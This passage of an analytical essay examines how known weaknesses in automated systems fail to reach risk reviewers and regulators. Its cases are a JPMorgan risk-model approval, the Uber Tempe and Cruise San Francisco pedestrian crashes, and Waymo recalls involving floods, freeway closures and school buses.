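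An author who breaks the results down by ODD attribute can still miss the failure. Suppose 10% of the test pedestrians appear in low sun and 15% on wet roads. The detector finds 94.3% of the people in low sun and 95.7% of those on wet roads, because most images in each group are easier ones with only one of the two conditions. A reader would see two slightly weak rows in a long table. The 71% detection rate appears only if the author reports results for low sun and wet roads combined.

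### Handovers between specialists

Besides averaging, a finding can lose its meaning because developers and safety engineers describe the world in different terms. A developer might report "recall of 0.71 under high specular reflection and low local contrast". The phrase is exact, but no ODD attribute corresponds to it, so a safety engineer going through the ODD line by line has nowhere to record it. Someone who understands both descriptions has to translate, and this may not be part of anyone's job.

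The work is divided among many specialists. Heyn (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten people about safety-critical machine learning, including a functional safety manager, a requirements engineer, a data scientist, a developer of machine learning models and the owner of a perception function. A finding about wet roads could concern all five. Ten interviews can show where findings are handed from one specialist to another, but not how often they get lost in the process.

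A larger interview study, *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar and Lewis, 2021), supports the general point that handovers are difficult. It drew on interviews with 45 practitioners at 28 organisations. Most of the difficulties it identified concerned communication, documentation, engineering and process, and smaller organisations and those new to machine learning struggled more. The study also describes a problem that researchers already knew from ordinary software. Teams split a system into components and agree on interfaces between them, but the interface descriptions are rarely complete, so people often need information that is missing from them.

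One organisation in the study used a model for quality control in a production process. A small in-house team built and used the product, while four data scientists at another company developed the model. The in-house team supplied confidential data, and the outside company provided an interface for the product to send inputs and receive answers. Relations between the teams were distant and formal. At another organisation, an eight-person team built a health product for a government client and received feedback only when something went wrong.

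A carmaker that buys its pedestrian detector from a supplier is in a similar position. If the contract requires a 97% detection rate and the supplier delivers 98%, the supplier has done what the carmaker asked. It may consider its detailed error figures a trade secret or have no reason to send them. The carmaker's risk team then depends on a finding that the supplier hasn't shared.

Nahar and Lewis studied how data scientists and software engineers work together, which is only part of the process that leads to an approval. They interviewed few managers and no clients, and developers on government projects declined interviews more often than others. In several organisations they could speak to only one person. Their study makes it plausible that findings get lost between teams, but they did not trace any finding from a test to a decision.

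A model card is a short document that describes a model's intended uses, training and limits. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Most models with substantial downloads had a card, but the cards varied widely in how informative they were. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and were least likely to complete the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact.

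The pattern would make sense if people find it easier to record what they did than where the result fails. Developers who leave the limitations section blank aren't necessarily hiding anything, since they may never have looked for limitations. Public model cards are also voluntary, whereas a risk team can refuse to approve a system until its questions are answered. The cards show what developers write when nobody insists on answers, and a carmaker that uses a freely available model as one component of its detector may be relying on documentation written under those conditions.

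Liang and colleagues also added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The additions were moderately correlated with a rise in weekly downloads. That gives developers some reason to write a card, though downloads don't measure whether anyone read the limitations section.

### Approvals that outlive the model

An accurate approval document can go out of date. The company retrains its detector every few months, and a new version may do worse in low sun on a wet road even though its overall score is almost the same. If the approval names the product instead of the model version, the company can install the new version under the old approval. The developers' latest tests show the worse performance, but nothing prompts the developers to send the results to the risk team, which believes it has finished its work.

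The opposite error, which is less dangerous, occurs when the developers fix the weakness but the old restriction stays in force. Owners then can't use a feature that now works, and people who have seen several pointless restrictions may start to ignore the ones that matter.

The arguments about outdated approvals and mismatched wording are based on how development works. The interview studies and the model-card study were not designed to count either problem. The evidence is firmer on what happens when a deadline or a commercial limit puts pressure on an approval, and the best-documented example comes from a bank.

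### JPMorgan's risk model in 2012

In 2012, traders in JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office (CIO) lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The press called the affair the "London Whale". A task force of the bank's managers investigated, and JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) announced their report in January 2013. The bank cautions in the filing that others, including regulators, may see the facts differently. The model at the centre of the report used no machine learning, but like the pedestrian detector, it needed approval from people who had not built it.

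The model calculated value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a short period. A one-day VaR of $100 million at 95% confidence means the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on about one trading day in 20. The bank set limits on VaR, so a model that produced lower figures would let traders hold larger positions.

In January 2012, the bank's VaR exceeded its firmwide limit, and the CIO was waiting for approval of a new model. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) lists the e-mails that staff exchanged that month. In one, an employee told a colleague to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation and QR", the groups that dealt with the bank's models. In another, an employee estimated that the new model would reduce the CIO's VaR from more than $115 million to about $76 million. The employee expected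 final approval the following Monday and wrote that "limit issues should therefore cease".

Senior managers were also counting on the lower figure. According to the bank's July 2012 slides, *CIO Task Force Update*, they temporarily raised the firmwide limit because they expected that figure. If the reviewers had refused, the bank would have been left with a breach that its managers had already planned to resolve.

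The independent Model Review Group approved the model in late January, knowing about a weakness in how the CIO ran it. The reviewers had found that staff calculated VaR on spreadsheets and that the process was "error prone", according to an account of the task force's report in CFO, a magazine for finance executives. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the report's appendix, which says the model ran through a series of Excel files that staff had to complete by hand. The person who developed the model had never built a VaR model before and had asked for support that the bank did not provide.

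The reviewers approved the model with a plan for the CIO to automate the calculation. The task force concluded that the reviewers had no basis for believing the CIO could do so on the proposed timetable. Neither the reviewers nor the CIO's risk staff checked whether the CIO had automated the calculation, and it had not. The reviewers had recorded the weakness and asked for a remedy, but the restriction existed only in the document, and the bank used the model as if the remedy were in place.

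The task force's report describes one error that staff discovered months later. To measure how much a rate had changed, the developer meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum, which halved every result. If a rate rose from 2% to 3%, the correct calculation was 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%, but the spreadsheet gave 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. This made the portfolio look less volatile than it was. The task force judged that the error had probably lowered the VaR, but could not determine by how much.

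When the reviewers approved the model, they accepted a manual process in which mistakes like this formula are likely and hard to notice. They did not accept the formula itself, because they did not know about it. Automation might not have helped by itself, since a program would have repeated the wrong formula. But someone would have had to go through the spreadsheets to write the program, and could have caught the mistake.

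Meanwhile the traders kept buying. The portfolio grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion on 30 March 2012, according to a summary of positions among the Senate exhibits. The new model was not the only cause. CFO reports that the CIO's risk committee met infrequently, some of its risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders, and its new chief risk officer was still learning the job. The Senate subcommittee also filed a group of exhibits under the heading of hiding losses. Still, VaR limits are meant to make people review positions as they grow, and in late January the bank replaced the measure that was prompting them to do so.

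Investors learned of the change after the bank's managers did. Better Markets' *JPMorgan tells SEC new VaR model didn't require prior disclosure* relays a press report on a letter from the bank's former chief financial officer to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what US companies tell investors. He called the new model an "interim change" and pointed out that the bank had reversed it before filing its quarterly report in May. The bank therefore believed that it had not made a model change as the disclosure rules define one. Whatever its legal merits, that reading would let a company rely on a faulty model for months without disclosing it, as long as the company dropped the model before its next report was due.

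The bank's directors also appear to have lacked information. According to JPMorgan Chase, a board committee recommended more systematic reports to directors on significant model risk and model approval. US bank supervisors had published guidance on model validation the year before the losses, so the idea of following up on a reviewer's conditions was not new.

### Reasons not to write it down

The affair also shows why employees might prefer not to record a problem. The bank's staff wrote those January e-mails to one another, and a Senate subcommittee later printed them as exhibits. Tesla's engineers are now in a comparable position, since NHTSA has asked for the internal records behind "Radar Saves Us". An engineer who writes that a detector misses 29% of pedestrians on wet roads at sunset has created evidence that the company knew about the failure.

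A company's lawyers can have good reasons to ask for careful wording. A ticket that calls a fault "lethal" before anyone has measured it could mislead a risk team as well as a jury. Caution becomes harmful when people leave out the number or the condition along with the adjective, or discuss the finding only by phone. Whoever writes the approval document may then hear that the camera is "a bit weak in glare", with no figure to include and no record to look up.

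It is difficult to measure how often this happens. Investigators can subpoena the messages people sent, but the JPMorgan exhibits cannot show what anyone there decided to leave out. A researcher would probably have to compare engineers' anonymous reports of a system's weaknesses with the company's own records.

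## What did the Uber and Cruise investigations find about known weaknesses?

Two crashes gave outsiders an unusually close look at how companies handle what they know about their automated cars. One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a street in 2023. The Uber investigation examined design choices staff had made before the crash. Journalists reported on a known weakness in how Cruise's cars handled children, and lawyers separately examined what the company told regulators after its crash.

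### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo driven by Uber's experimental driving system hit a woman at 39 mph in Tempe, Arizona, and killed her. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, 380 feet from the nearest crossing. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States but does not assign legal blame.

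The car was inside its ODD. Uber allowed testing in Tempe only on mapped routes, at up to 45 mph, and not on highways or in heavy rain or snow, but it set no limits on lighting. The road was dry and lit, and Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. None of the limits dealt with pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The table shows how the software classified her.

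| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
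| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path using its past positions and a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle, that goal was to follow its lane. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its past positions, so it repeatedly treated the woman as a new object. It treated her as stationary or travelling along the left lane, when she was walking across it.

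Uber's software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were at a crossing. It could still predict from a person's speed that they would cross elsewhere, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one. The failure therefore depended on the missing goal and the unstable classification occurring together, much as low sun and a wet road can combine. The software might have coped if it had steadily recognised a pedestrian in the same place, or if the object it kept reclassifying really had been following its lane.

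The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The delay also gave the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began. Even after the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Because hard braking couldn't do so, the car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and planned a gentle slowdown.

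Removing the delay alone might have made only a modest difference. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking of 7 metres per second squared. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within those limits, starting 1.2 seconds before impact, would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. With the build-up limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. A safety review would have needed to consider the delay and the build-up limit together.

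The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which turned off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car's braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same car model and a dummy, and found that the car either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

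### Who knew, and who assessed the risk?

NTSB recorded Uber's reasons for most of these choices, and what protection remained.

| Design choice | Uber's reason | Remaining protection |
|---|---|---|
| No goal of crossing the road away from a crossing | None recorded | An operator trained to watch for such pedestrians |
| One-second delay before emergency braking | False alarms | The operator |
| Volvo's emergency braking turned off | Radar interference, and no way to rank two braking commands | Uber's weaker braking, and the operator |
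| One operator per car instead of two, from autumn 2017 | A new tablet made note-taking easier, and more cars could run | The remaining operator |

All four choices relied on one person watching the road. On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. It also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators as contributing causes.

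Uber had reason to doubt this protection. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it used video from cameras inside the cars to catch 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. Supervisors checked the video only occasionally, usually after someone reported a possible violation. Research on automation also shows that people monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails.

People across Uber knew about the pedestrian problem. Trainers used motorised dummies to teach operators to watch for people crossing in the wrong place, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. Uber was therefore training its staff for a hazard that its software did not properly allow for. Engineers at both Uber and Volvo knew about the disabled braking, because Volvo had given Uber a way to turn it off.

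The NTSB does not identify who approved each choice, and it cites no document in which Uber assessed the risks. Such a document may exist, but nobody at Uber was specifically assigned to write one. Uber's automated-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations had a safety manager's duties but no experience in safety management.

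This is an extreme case of developers not passing on a finding, because there was no separate risk team to receive it. The rule against phones shows a different gap, where a company documents a protection but operates without it. Uber had the rule and the cameras to enforce it, but barely used the cameras. Arizona could not have caught either problem by reviewing an application, because it didn't require one to test a car with a person inside.

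Uber fixed some of the problems within nine months, which suggests that the technical obstacles were manageable. It moved its own radars to another frequency, worked with Volvo on which system should have priority, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, its September 2018 software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. However, Uber ran that simulation itself, and its engineers already knew which situation the software had to handle.

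In March 2019, an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, so no criminal trial examined the company's design choices.

### Cruise's cars and children

Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, with no operator in the car to act as a last safeguard. In November 2023 the news site The Intercept published a story based on the company's internal safety material. According to Futurism's summary of the story, Cruise had long known that its cars struggled to recognise children and risked hitting them, but kept the cars on the road. After one simulation, somebody at Cruise wrote that "we can't rule out that a fully autonomous vehicle might have struck the child".

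The Intercept also reported that the cars had trouble detecting construction pits, and that in one test a car detected a child-sized dummy but hit it anyway. Training the car to recognise more children might not have helped in that test, because it failed to respond properly after detecting the dummy. According to the same story, Cruise reduced its daytime driving to limit its cars' exposure to children. This would make encounters with children rarer without making any single encounter safer.

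Cruise rejected the criticism. In TheStreet's *General Motors’ Cruise defends itself from recent allegations*, the company said its cars had "always detected and exercised appropriate caution around pedestrians". It also said it had the lowest tolerance for risk involving children, and that its driverless operations had always outperformed a human benchmark. It said it could not share its internal data on the training and testing in question.

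The claim about the benchmark could be true even if The Intercept was right. Suppose children make up 2% of the pedestrians that a fleet encounters, and human drivers are equally likely to hit a child or an adult. If the cars are 30% safer than human drivers around adults but five times as dangerous around children, their overall risk relative to human drivers is 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 5, or about 0.79, so the fleet as a whole would still look about 21% safer.

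The claim that the cars had "always" detected pedestrians is harder to reconcile with the safety material, unless Cruise meant only its trips on public roads. Its record there was good but limited. The October 2023 crash was the first in more than five million miles in which a Cruise car injured a pedestrian. By the rule of three, five million miles without an injury rules out, with 95% confidence, only injury rates above about one per 1.7 million miles. That figure covers all pedestrians, so we can infer very little from it about children.

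Reports from the public do not fill the gap. According to 404 Media, NHTSA wrote when it began investigating Cruise that the total number of relevant pedestrian incidents was unknown. Emails from the San Francisco mayor's office showed one of the main reasons: people had no easy way to report unsafe driving by an automated vehicle to the agency. A child's near miss at a crossing, for example, might never have appeared in NHTSA's figures.

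If The Intercept's account is accurate, Cruise staff wrote the weakness down, and the company changed its operating hours in response. Cruise failed in the risk it accepted and in what it told people outside the company. Families on the street were exposed to that risk and had only general assurances about the cars. Outsiders cannot judge how large the risk was, because the sentence about the simulation doesn't include an error rate or describe the conditions, and Cruise did not release the data behind it.

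### The crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a person driving a Nissan hit a woman who had stepped onto a crossing against the signal in central San Francisco. The impact threw her into the next lane, where a driverless Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Cruise later explained that its car had mistaken the collision for a side impact, then pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her. She survived with severe injuries.

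The second movement was a safety feature. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) explains that the car was trying to reach a minimal risk condition. Pulling out of traffic is usually a sensible way for a Level 4 car to do this. In this case, it was safe only if no one was under the car, and the car failed to detect the woman there.

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the car had several possible ways to avoid the first impact, which Cruise had described as unavoidable. The software did not recognise that the Nissan was about to hit somebody in the next lane, and it lost track of the woman after the Nissan hit her. It also failed to detect her under the car, although part of her legs was visible to one camera. The paper also points out that Cruise could have prevented the dragging by requiring any car that had hit a pedestrian to wait until remote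 staff confirmed it was safe to move. This would sometimes leave a car blocking a lane for a few minutes, which seems a minor drawback.

It is unclear whether anyone at Cruise had foreseen such a failure, because the main review did not cover that question. Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine Cruise's dealings with regulators, and Cruise (2024) published the firm's report in January. The lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. They excluded the safety of the cars and the company's safety processes, which they considered a matter for engineers. The engineering firm Exponent investigated the technical cause of this one crash. We therefore can't learn from the law firm's review who at Cruise had accepted the risk to children, or on what evidence.

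### What Cruise's staff knew by morning

The lawyers did reconstruct how news of the dragging moved through the company overnight.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Late evening | A contractor at the scene sees blood and skin two or three car lengths from where the car stopped |
| 12:16 a.m. | Communications staff draft a line for reporters stating that the car stopped immediately after the impact |
| 2:14 a.m. | The full video from the car becomes available, but nobody receives a notification |
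| 2:23 a.m. | The contractor's photos and videos are in the incident database |
| 3:45 a.m. | A director posts on the company's incident channel that the car moved with the pedestrian underneath |
| 6:28 a.m. | Staff receive a link to the full video |

Some contractors probably knew of the dragging much earlier. Fortune (2024) reports that a three-second video reached the remote assistance centre in Arizona within seconds of the impact, though by then the car had begun to pull over. A Cruise employee who later interviewed staff there noted that one of them "could see and hear the bumps". *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* concludes that the remote team seemed to know of the dragging almost at once. The law firm, however, found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew that night. One of the two remote operators mentioned in the notes declined an interview and the other did not reply.

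The two accounts are compatible if the contractors knew and the employees did not. The contractor at the scene took more than 100 photos and videos. Instead of posting them in the usual channel, he brought his phone to a Cruise building as instructed. He believed the instruction was meant to protect the woman's privacy. Meanwhile, senior staff were preoccupied with news reports that blamed their car for the whole accident and did not mention the Nissan. They spent much of the night discussing how to use a 14-second video that proved the reports wrong but ended before the dragging began.

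By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman, including some who were about to brief officials.

### What regulators were told

In their first meetings with NHTSA, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and others, Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. They planned to play the full video without commentary and assumed that officials would ask questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video clearly. The DMV maintained that Cruise had shown it only part of the accident, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. The lawyers could not establish for certain which video the DMV saw.

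Even with a good connection, officials might have missed the dragging. The 45-second video showed nine camera views at once, and the dragging was visible in one of them. Officials who had just heard about a hit-and-run driver would naturally have watched the Nissan. Nothing in the video directed them to the dragging, just as nothing in a test log of 20,000 rows directs a reader to the 87 misses scattered through it.

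Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish that Cruise's staff had set out to mislead regulators. NHTSA did receive a copy of the full video within hours of its meeting, and Cruise staff openly discussed the dragging with San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments. But Cruise and General Motors were paying for the review, and the lawyers did not interview the officials who felt misled. The lawyers also blamed Cruise's poor leadership, its "us versus them" attitude to regulators and its failure to understand its duty to be open. Cruise kept giving journalists an incomplete account after it knew about the dragging.

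Luu, who wrote a detailed summary of the review, argues that this behaviour is normal in the technology industry and probably more open than that of most large technology companies. He attributes the harsh verdict to a clash with the culture of safety-critical engineering. This is plausible, but a regulator deciding whether driverless cars may stay on the road cannot judge them by the software industry's standards.

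The DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October 2023. Cruise then stopped its driverless operations nationwide, and its chief executive resigned in November. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened investigations by January 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Cruise faced a possible fine of $1.5 million in California over the omitted details, and had offered to pay $75,000.

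Cruise settled with the California Public Utilities Commission for $112,500 in 2024. That September it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for failing to report the crash fully. In November it admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. All three penalties were for what Cruise had told officials about the crash, not for how its cars behaved around children. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December.

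## Does narrowing the domain after a failure work?

A robotaxi company can keep operating after a failure by narrowing its ODD to exclude the conditions in which its cars failed. It can widen the ODD again after repairing the software. Waymo has tried several versions of this approach since 2025, and its recall filings show how they turned out. A recall is a manufacturer's formal notice to NHTSA of a safety defect. For a robotaxi, the remedy may be a software update or just a new limit on where the cars go.

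Waymo owns its cars and can restrict the whole fleet to a narrower ODD within a day, whereas Tesla's system relies on alerts to drivers. Waymo told California's utilities commission that the ODD for its driverless service in the state consists of a statement and a map that the DMV has approved.

A new restriction is useful only if it can be stated in observable terms and the car can follow it. The incidents should then stop and not return when the company lifts the restriction.

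### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going.

The car detected the flood but responded to it wrongly. More training images of floods would probably not have helped, and neither would a runtime alarm, because the car already had the information an alarm would have provided. It needed a better rule for what to do after detecting a flood. The right rule is not obvious on a fast road, where a car that stops for every large puddle may be hit from behind.

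Waymo restricted its service the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from times and places with an "elevated risk" of flooding on higher-speed roads. Four days later, its internal Safety Board decided to recall all 3,791 vehicles that could drive themselves without a person inside. On 11 May, NHTSA noted in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that Waymo was still developing the final remedy and told it to file an amended report once it had one.

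The filing gives no rainfall threshold and no list of roads, so an outsider could not check whether a particular trip was allowed. Waymo may well have exact values internally. The cars can follow the map changes easily because they can determine their location. The weather controls are less reliable because they exclude conditions that make floods likely, and somebody has to predict those conditions in time.

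Suppose Waymo's cars drive two million miles a week and would meet a dangerous flood once every million miles. A restriction that prevents 90% of those encounters still leaves one every five weeks.

About a month after the restrictions began, two Waymo cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm. Waymo then suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas, according to SFist (2026). The Dallas Observer article *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* reported that the suspension covered six cities across Texas, Georgia and Tennessee. It also cited a New York Times report that Waymo had expected to fix the software without interrupting service.

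Either the weather controls did not react to the Atlanta storm in time, or Waymo had made them too narrow. The recall covers only "higher speed roadways", and the Atlanta cars may have been on slower streets. Suspending service in a whole city is a much cruder restriction, but anyone can check it, and it does not depend on the cars assessing the weather.

The company with the pedestrian detector could use a similar substitute if its cars cannot measure water on the road. It could stop them from driving whenever the sun is below 15 degrees and a weather service has recorded rain in the past three hours. The company would lose many trips on roads that had already dried, and the rule would still not cover a street that a cleaning truck had just sprayed.

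### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began driverless freeway service in California in November 2025. A year later it had opened freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The table shows what happened on those freeways in 2026. The April to June entries come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the August entry from Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, and the autumn counts from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

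| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, cars pass ramp closure signs and enter planned construction zones in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how it handles closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
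| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software on all its driverless cars |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to return to freeways |
| August | Waymo expands its service area in California |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | The California DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall, covering 4,488 vehicles |

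A "no freeways" restriction is easy to follow because every freeway is on the map and the car plans its own route, so it doesn't have to recognise anything on the road. A "no construction zones" restriction is much harder. Waymo can map planned roadworks if it learns of them in time, but a car that meets an unplanned closure has to recognise the signs and cones, which the cars in Phoenix had failed to do.

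The Phoenix and Bay Area incidents also had partly different causes. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closure signs on the ramps. In the Bay Area, cars already on the freeway entered the closed lanes from the next lane because the software put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. By then Waymo had either lifted the April restrictions or never applied them there. One passenger told CBS News that in May his car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

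In its first recall report, filed on 17 June, Waymo described the remedy only as "software improvements" and additional operating procedures. In the amended version of 2 July, Waymo said the new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

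The filing does not describe how Waymo tested the repair before returning to freeways, and the first weeks of driving could not have shown much about whether it worked. The 13 spring incidents fell on only three days. All the cars ran similar software, so a single confusing closure could catch several of them, and the incidents are better counted as three events. Three events in 38 days is about one every 13 days. At that rate, Waymo would have had a 58% chance of a first week without an incident even if the repair had done nothing. By the rule of three, it would have needed about 38 days without an event to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all, and about a year to be as confident that it had fallen tenfold. These figures assume the same amount of freeway driving as in the spring.

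Waymo counted 11 incidents in 40 days in the autumn, close to the spring total. The similar totals do not show that the repair had no effect, because the fleet had grown and Waymo has not published how many freeway miles its cars drove in either period. The spring filing covers entries into construction zones and the autumn one covers closed lanes, which may not be quite the same thing. Rivers' figures also begin on 1 October, so they do not show whether the cars had stayed out of closed lanes over the summer.

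Still, the condition returned after the repair. The DMV said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. It cited three cars that entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another that tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles as they slowed traffic on Interstate 280. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the Burlingame incident to 5 November. This may be the same three-car incident that Waymo dates to 9 November, in which case one of the dates is wrong.

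The DMV will lift its ban once Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The ban applies only in California, but Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. That halt is also the interim remedy for the new recall, because Waymo had no final repair at the end of November. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo said that none of the closed-lane incidents involved an injury or a collision.

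Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, this time with the repair already installed. It concerned a car that had followed a police officer's directions at a junction, briefly lost sight of the officer and then been in a collision. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November and did not need to close any roads to its cars.

### School buses

Waymo responded to its school bus failures by repairing the software, without changing the ODD. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a Waymo car in Atlanta that stopped for one on 22 September 2025, then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off.

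Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how this could happen. The software had long included features to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A version released in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. While the car waited for a school bus, the software could now determine that the car was in the bus's way and should move. Whoever approved the earlier version could not have seen this behaviour in its test results, because only the new version had it.

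Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

Officials in Texas asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. The company declined because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A restriction limited to the hours when school buses run would have been easy to write, and a car would have needed only a clock and a map to follow it. It would also have protected children if the fixes proved incomplete.

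According to The Robot Report, Austin's school district recorded 19 violations, including five after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem.

The NTSB is investigating a later case in Austin, from 12 January 2026. According to its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the morning was clear and dry, and an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

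The November update was meant to keep cars from moving off when their software classified them as blocking a bus. Even if it worked perfectly, it could not have corrected the agent's answer. Waymo had addressed one of at least two causes of the failure, while a restriction on driving near school buses would have covered both.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into whether the remedy was adequate. The agency found that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the update (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*). The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA will also use it to look for the causes of the later incidents.

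Even if most of the incidents happened after the repair, the weekly rate could have fallen. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, while almost a year passed between the repair and the query. If there were 40 incidents in the first nine weeks and 60 in the next 50 weeks, most would have come after the repair, but the rate would have fallen from 4.4 to 1.2 per week. The total number of incidents is not public, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual rates.

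Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation and schools were closed for part of that time. NHTSA could settle much of the question by publishing monthly counts of incidents and of stopped buses the cars met.

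### A good average and a serious failure

Waymo's own figures compare very favourably with those for human drivers. Potter reports that the company claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes over the miles its cars drove without a human driver. When it announced the school-bus recall, Waymo also said it had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) and found that Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew, but that its crash rate per mile was falling.

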